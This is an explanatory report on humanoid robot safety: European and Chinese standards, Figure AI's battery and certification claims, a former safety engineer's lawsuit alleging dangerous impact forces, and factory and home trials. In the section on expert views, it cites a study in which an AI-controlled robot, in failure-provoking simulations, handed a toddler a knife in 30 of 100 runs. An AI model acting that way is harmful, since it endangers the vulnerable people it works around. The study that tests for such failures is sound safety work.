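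Europe began adopting ISO 25785-1 on 9 January 2026 under the European committee CEN/TC 310, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The Serbian standards institute (ISS), in its own *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* (2026), lists the European draft as identical to ISO's and links it to the Machinery Regulation, but does not mark it as harmonised.

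After adoption, the European Commission would still have to list the standard in the Official Journal before it created a presumption of conformity. That presumption would benefit factory humanoids but not home humanoids. If ISO publishes the standard in mid-2028, manufacturers will by then have spent about a year and a half under the Regulation justifying their balancing systems from their own risk assessments.

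### China

China is writing standards faster and on more subjects. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft plan was open for comment from 25 August to 23 September. It covers testing, key technologies, uses and safety governance, along with a system for grading what humanoids can do and a unique identifier for each robot. The ministry wants more than 200 companies to promote and apply the standards.

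The market regulator then approved six national standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (October 2026) lists their subjects as general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation, and simulation platforms for testing. Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi Robotics helped draft the perception standard. It is a recommended standard, so its number begins with GB/T rather than the GB used for mandatory ones.

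None of the six standards is mainly about safety, although the one on motion control may well be relevant to balance. Gasgoo describes the perception standard as a way to compare products and reconcile differing technical requirements. A buyer might learn from it how well a robot detects objects, but not how often the robot falls or what happens to a person when it does. The safety standards in the August plan may cover falls and their effects on people, and a separate national standard on remotely operated robots has opened for comment.

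### Expert views on readiness

OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO* quotes Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, as saying that all humanoids currently "have to work within a work cell" that keeps people away. Agility intends Digit 5 to work without one, but the robot does not ship until 2027. The company has a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, told Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 enclosure. If those figures are in feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 m²).

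Some in the industry worry that strict rules will slow innovation. Novanta says that the ISO group, like Vicentini, prefers setting goals to prescribing methods. The worry is somewhat justified for rules on how a robot must stop, but less so for a limit on injuries, which lets manufacturers choose how to meet it.

Other experts doubt that companies' current evidence shows much about safety. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who argues that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot does in ideal conditions. Homes have children, pets, clutter and changing light, and the rare situations there are the ones that hurt people. Cass wants manufacturers to show that they collect failures and learn from them, and thinks humanoids are about ten years behind self-driving cars in this. His company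 sells data services, so he has an interest in this view, but Agility's chairman, Damion Shelton (2026), made a similar point to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that safety often lags behind technical ability and that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data".

A standard for balance would also not cover whether the robot's software makes sensible decisions. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulations designed to provoke failures, a robot controlled by one AI model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

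Suppliers have begun to sell help with certification. Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* that the chipmaker Nvidia introduced Halos for Robotics, a package of computing hardware, safety software and an inspection lab, in June 2026. The lab prepares manufacturers for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, and Agility was the first to use the system. Halos may help replace unrated onboard computers like the one in Ding and colleagues' test cell, but the manufacturer would still have to prove that its own balancing software can bring the robot safely to rest.

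## What has Figure certified, and what is alleged about its robots?

Figure set out its certification plans in January 2025, shortly before it shifted its focus from factories to homes. Culverhouse (2025), in *Figure AI intends to ship 100,000 humanoids by 2029*, reported that the company was building a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety at its Californian headquarters. Robert Gruendel, a former Amazon safety engineer who led the project, announced it on LinkedIn and said Figure had agreed a plan with a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL), a private laboratory that OSHA recognises to certify products. According to Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace*, the laboratory would certify the robot's battery, functional safety control system and electrical system to industrial standards.

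The Center itself would test how well the robot balanced while standing and moving, whether it detected people and four-legged pets, and whether its AI behaved safely. According to heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*, Figure promised quarterly reports that would include its failures. Gruendel also argued that certification should match where the robot is used. A sensor that passes a test for office equipment may not work in a harsh factory or outdoors.

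Figure published two accounts of F.03 in 2025, a launch announcement and an article on its battery. Together, they do not cover most of the January plan.

| Subject | Plan in January 2025 | What the two accounts of F.03 report |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | NRTL certification | UN 38.3 achieved; conflicting statements on UL 2271 |
| Functional safety control system | NRTL certification | No result |
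| Electrical system | NRTL certification | No result |
| Balance, detection of people and pets, AI behaviour | Figure's own tests, with quarterly reports | No test results |

A company may keep certification private until a product goes on sale, so Figure's silence does not prove that the work failed, but outsiders have nothing to check. Agility, by contrast, has at least published a Performance Level for the functions of Digit's safety controller. Even a certificate for Figure's control system might not cover the balancing software, the part that Ding and colleagues could not certify in the Siemens test cell.

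### What the battery tests cover

F.03's battery stores 2.3 kWh, roughly 17,000 times the energy the robot would release by falling over. The main danger is thermal runaway, in which one cell overheats and makes neighbouring cells overheat too. Fire safety matters a great deal because the battery is in the robot's torso and Figure wants the robot to recharge itself in people's homes.

Figure said in its launch announcement that F.03's battery had achieved UN 38.3 certification. UN 38.3 is a series of United Nations tests of whether lithium batteries are safe to transport, covering conditions such as low air pressure, vibration, shock and short circuits. Transport rules generally require it for lithium batteries, including those in phones, so passing is a condition of shipping the robot and does little to distinguish F.03 from other products.

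UL 2271 is a safety standard for the batteries of light electric vehicles, such as electric bicycles and scooters. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* describes 23 primary tests, including tests for mechanical stress, repeated charging, temperature and electromagnetic interference. The company writes that no safety standard for robot batteries existed, so it worked with a nationally recognized testing laboratory (NRTL) to develop one for humanoids.

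Figure's article contradicts itself on whether the battery has passed. The main text describes the battery as "in process to be certified" to both standards, while the conclusion calls F.03 the first robot battery "certified to a UL safety standard". The cells already had UL certificates, but those do not cover the whole pack. The cautious reading is that UN 38.3 was complete and UL 2271 was still pending in 2025. A certificate number or an entry in the laboratory's public listings would settle the question, but Figure gives neither and does not name the laboratory.

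Figure's own tests are more informative than the certification claims. Its engineers required that no flame leave the battery pack if a single cell failed catastrophically. They heated a cell until it went into thermal runaway, and the company reports that the pack contained the flame and limited the spread of heat to other cells. The pack can also survive a one-metre drop onto concrete in any orientation. However, the flame requirement covers only one failing cell, and a severe crush could damage several at once.

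In June 2025, before he left, Gruendel wrote that Figure had designed what it believed was the safest lithium-ion battery on the humanoid market, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post about his later lawsuit. His complaints concern how the robot moves, which neither battery standard covers.

### Softer surfaces and faster motors

F.03 has foam of several densities where a moving joint could pinch someone, and it is covered in soft textiles instead of hard machined parts. It also weighs 9% less than F.02. These are sensible changes to the design itself, which is the first step in reducing risk under ISO 12100.

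F.03's lower mass makes little difference. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) gives its mass as 61 kg, which implies about 67 kg for F.02. In the spring model behind the contact limits, that difference raises the permissible speed for a blow to the chest from about 0.41 to 0.43 m/s. At the top walking speed Fox gives, 1.2 m/s, the same model predicts a peak force of about 790 N on the chest, against a limit of 280 N. The model ignores the foam and textiles, which would lower the peak, but Figure has not published by how much.

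Figure says the new motors can move twice as fast, mainly so that the robot can pick up and place items more quickly. Doubling an arm's speed doubles the peak force in the spring model and quadruples the arm's kinetic energy. Software could slow the arm near people, but the launch announcement gives no speed limit for that situation. It also gives no contact forces and names no robot safety standard. The fingertip sensors can detect a force equal to the weight of three grams, which helps the robot hold fragile objects, but they cannot detect a collision at the elbow.

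A job advertisement gives a better idea of the standards Figure has in mind. Figure's *Robotic Safety Engineer* (2026), posted in February, asks for in-depth knowledge of four:

- R15.06, the US edition of ISO 10218
- R15.08, a US standard for industrial mobile robots
- IEC 62061, on the functional safety of machinery
- IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety on which IEC 62061 builds

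Applicants also need a record of obtaining NRTL certification for products on the market. The successful candidate would "create and implement a holistic strategy for consumer safety in the home" and lead certification. Figure was hiring for this work five months after Gruendel left. The advertisement is not evidence that any robot meets the four standards, and the two robot standards among them are for industry.

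### Gruendel's lawsuit

Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. He sued on 21 November in the federal court for the Northern District of California, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel was "terminated for poor performance" and called the allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

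Gruendel alleges that in his first week, in autumn 2024, he found no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for the robots. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes this part of the complaint. Figure was then two years old and had hired him to work on safety, so his claim that it still had no system for tracking near misses the following summer is more damaging. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in its stainless-steel door.

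He also alleges that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency-stop controls. According to Gizmodo, Figure at first cooperated with his effort to add an emergency stop to protect staff, then more or less abandoned it. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* lists the emergency-stop certification among the safety measures that Figure allegedly removed or downgraded. If so, this directly affects the January plan, because an emergency stop is a main function of a safety control system. Figure may have dropped the certification because a balancing robot is difficult to stop or because it lacked interest, but neither reason would justify letting staff stand next to the robot in the meantime.

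Gruendel presented a safety plan to investors during fundraising. He says that it contributed to their decision to invest and that Figure then cut it back. Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, reports that the plan was allegedly "gutted" in the month the funding round closed, whereas Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, places the cut before impact tests that Gruendel ran in July. The timing matters to the claim that Figure misled investors, because Figure could have disclosed the cut before they invested only if it was made before the round closed.

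The court could rule on Gruendel's claims without deciding whether the robots are safe. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that he relies on two California anti-retaliation laws and the general rule against dismissals that violate public policy. One of the laws protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, so he could win even if his measurements were wrong. Figure could win by showing that it dismissed him for another reason, whether or not the measurements were right.

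Another provision creates a presumption of retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, although the employer can rebut it. Gruendel says he received a raise of $10,000 a year and a favourable review in late July, and that Figure gave a "change in business direction" as its reason for dismissing him. Figure later cited poor performance to CNBC, and the difference may matter to a jury. No ruling or settlement is known as of early December 2026, so the allegations remain untested in court.

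### Twenty times the pain threshold

Gruendel alleges that during impact tests in July 2025, the F.02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

Press accounts of the complaint do not give the force in newtons, and it cannot be calculated from the multiple of twenty alone, because ISO/TS 15066 sets different limits for different body parts and types of contact. Twenty times the limit is 2,200 N for slow contact with the abdomen and 8,800 N for a brief blow to the thigh.

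The peak force also depends on the target's stiffness. In the spring model, an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg would have to move at 8.4 m/s to reach 2,800 N against something with the mass and stiffness that the specification gives for a chest. That force is twenty times the chest's limit for slow contact. If the target were nine times as stiff, 2.8 m/s would be enough. These forces are well beyond the model's intended range, so the speeds only show how sensitive the result is to stiffness. A rigid plate would give a higher peak than the device required for a proper contact test, which is as springy as human flesh.

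It would also help to know whether the robot made a movement it might make in normal work. Engineers sometimes remove software limits to test what a machine's motors can do in the worst case. This is legitimate, because software can fail, but it doesn't measure how hard the robot hits during a household chore. The finding would be much more serious if F.02 produced such forces with its usual limits in place.

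Figure could resolve most of this by publishing the test. It would need to give the force, contact area, target, speed and software settings, and repeat the measurements on F.03.

### Behind barriers at BMW

F.02's longest known factory job was at BMW's Spartanburg plant, where it picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture for welding. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) relays BMW's account of a ten-month pilot in which F.02 moved more than 90,000 parts over about 1,250 operating hours and helped build more than 30,000 cars. BMW also described additional safety barriers and partitions.

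The early part of the deployment was smaller than Figure suggested. Chief executive Brett Adcock wrote in February 2025 that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. Fortune reported in April, citing a BMW spokesperson, that a single robot had practised outside production hours until some time in March. It then began the same single task during live production, still as the only robot, and placed parts inside a contained work cell. BMW would not comment on the discrepancy, and Figure did not respond to Fortune. The later totals show that the robot did real work, but they do not show that Adcock's February claim was accurate.

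Whichever account is right, the pilot is weak evidence about safety near people. Even if nobody was hurt, 1,250 hours could only rule out injury rates above about 2,400 per million hours, a limit about fifty times higher than the one from Agility's record. Barriers also kept people away from the robots, as they did with Agility's.

F.03 may now be at the same plant. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports in its profile *Figure AI* that 40 of the robots are at Spartanburg, although Adcock (2026) and Figure have publicised F.03's work in homes more heavily. BMW or Figure would need to confirm that number and how any fences around the robots are arranged.

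### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026 Figure reported trials of its F.03 robot in 30 homes around San Francisco Bay. The robot used Helix 2.5, the company's latest AI model, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Figure had trained the model on these tasks elsewhere but had collected no training data in the 30 homes.

*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the results, reports that the robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. If a person had to step in for safety, the team stopped the trial and counted it as a failure. This strict and sensible rule implies that somebody was watching and ready to intervene. The 183 failures also include ordinary mistakes, such as a folded towel that never reached the basket, so the total does not show how often the robot came close to hurting someone. That would be the most useful number for a safety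 assessment.

智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a Chinese report on Figure's videos, describes staff scattering objects around a room and a person handing the robot a basket. A handover puts a person within reach of the robot's arms, but these people were there for a trial and knew what to expect. Adcock wrote that Figure had rented the homes, so they were not families going about their day.

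The trials also covered little operating time. Park gives time limits of one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. With at most 15 toys, four towels and two pillows per trial, the 420 trials could have lasted no more than about 72 hours. Even if no one was injured in that time, the trials could only rule out an injury rate above about one per 24 hours of work. They were designed to test whether the robot could do chores in unfamiliar rooms, and they are much better evidence about that.

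### The end of F.02

Figure has since destroyed most of the robots behind its factory record and Gruendel's impact tests. Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026), published on 30 September, describes how the company trained the robots to jump into molten steel at a foundry in Finland. It says this protected proprietary hardware and saved technical staff the time of taking each robot apart. A few remain in storage at Figure's headquarters, so somebody could in principle repeat the impact tests.

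The results would not transfer directly to F.03, which has a softer covering, less mass, faster motors and different software. Some of these changes should reduce the force of a collision and others could increase it. Figure's launch announcement includes no measurements showing which effect is larger, and the company is already working on F.04.
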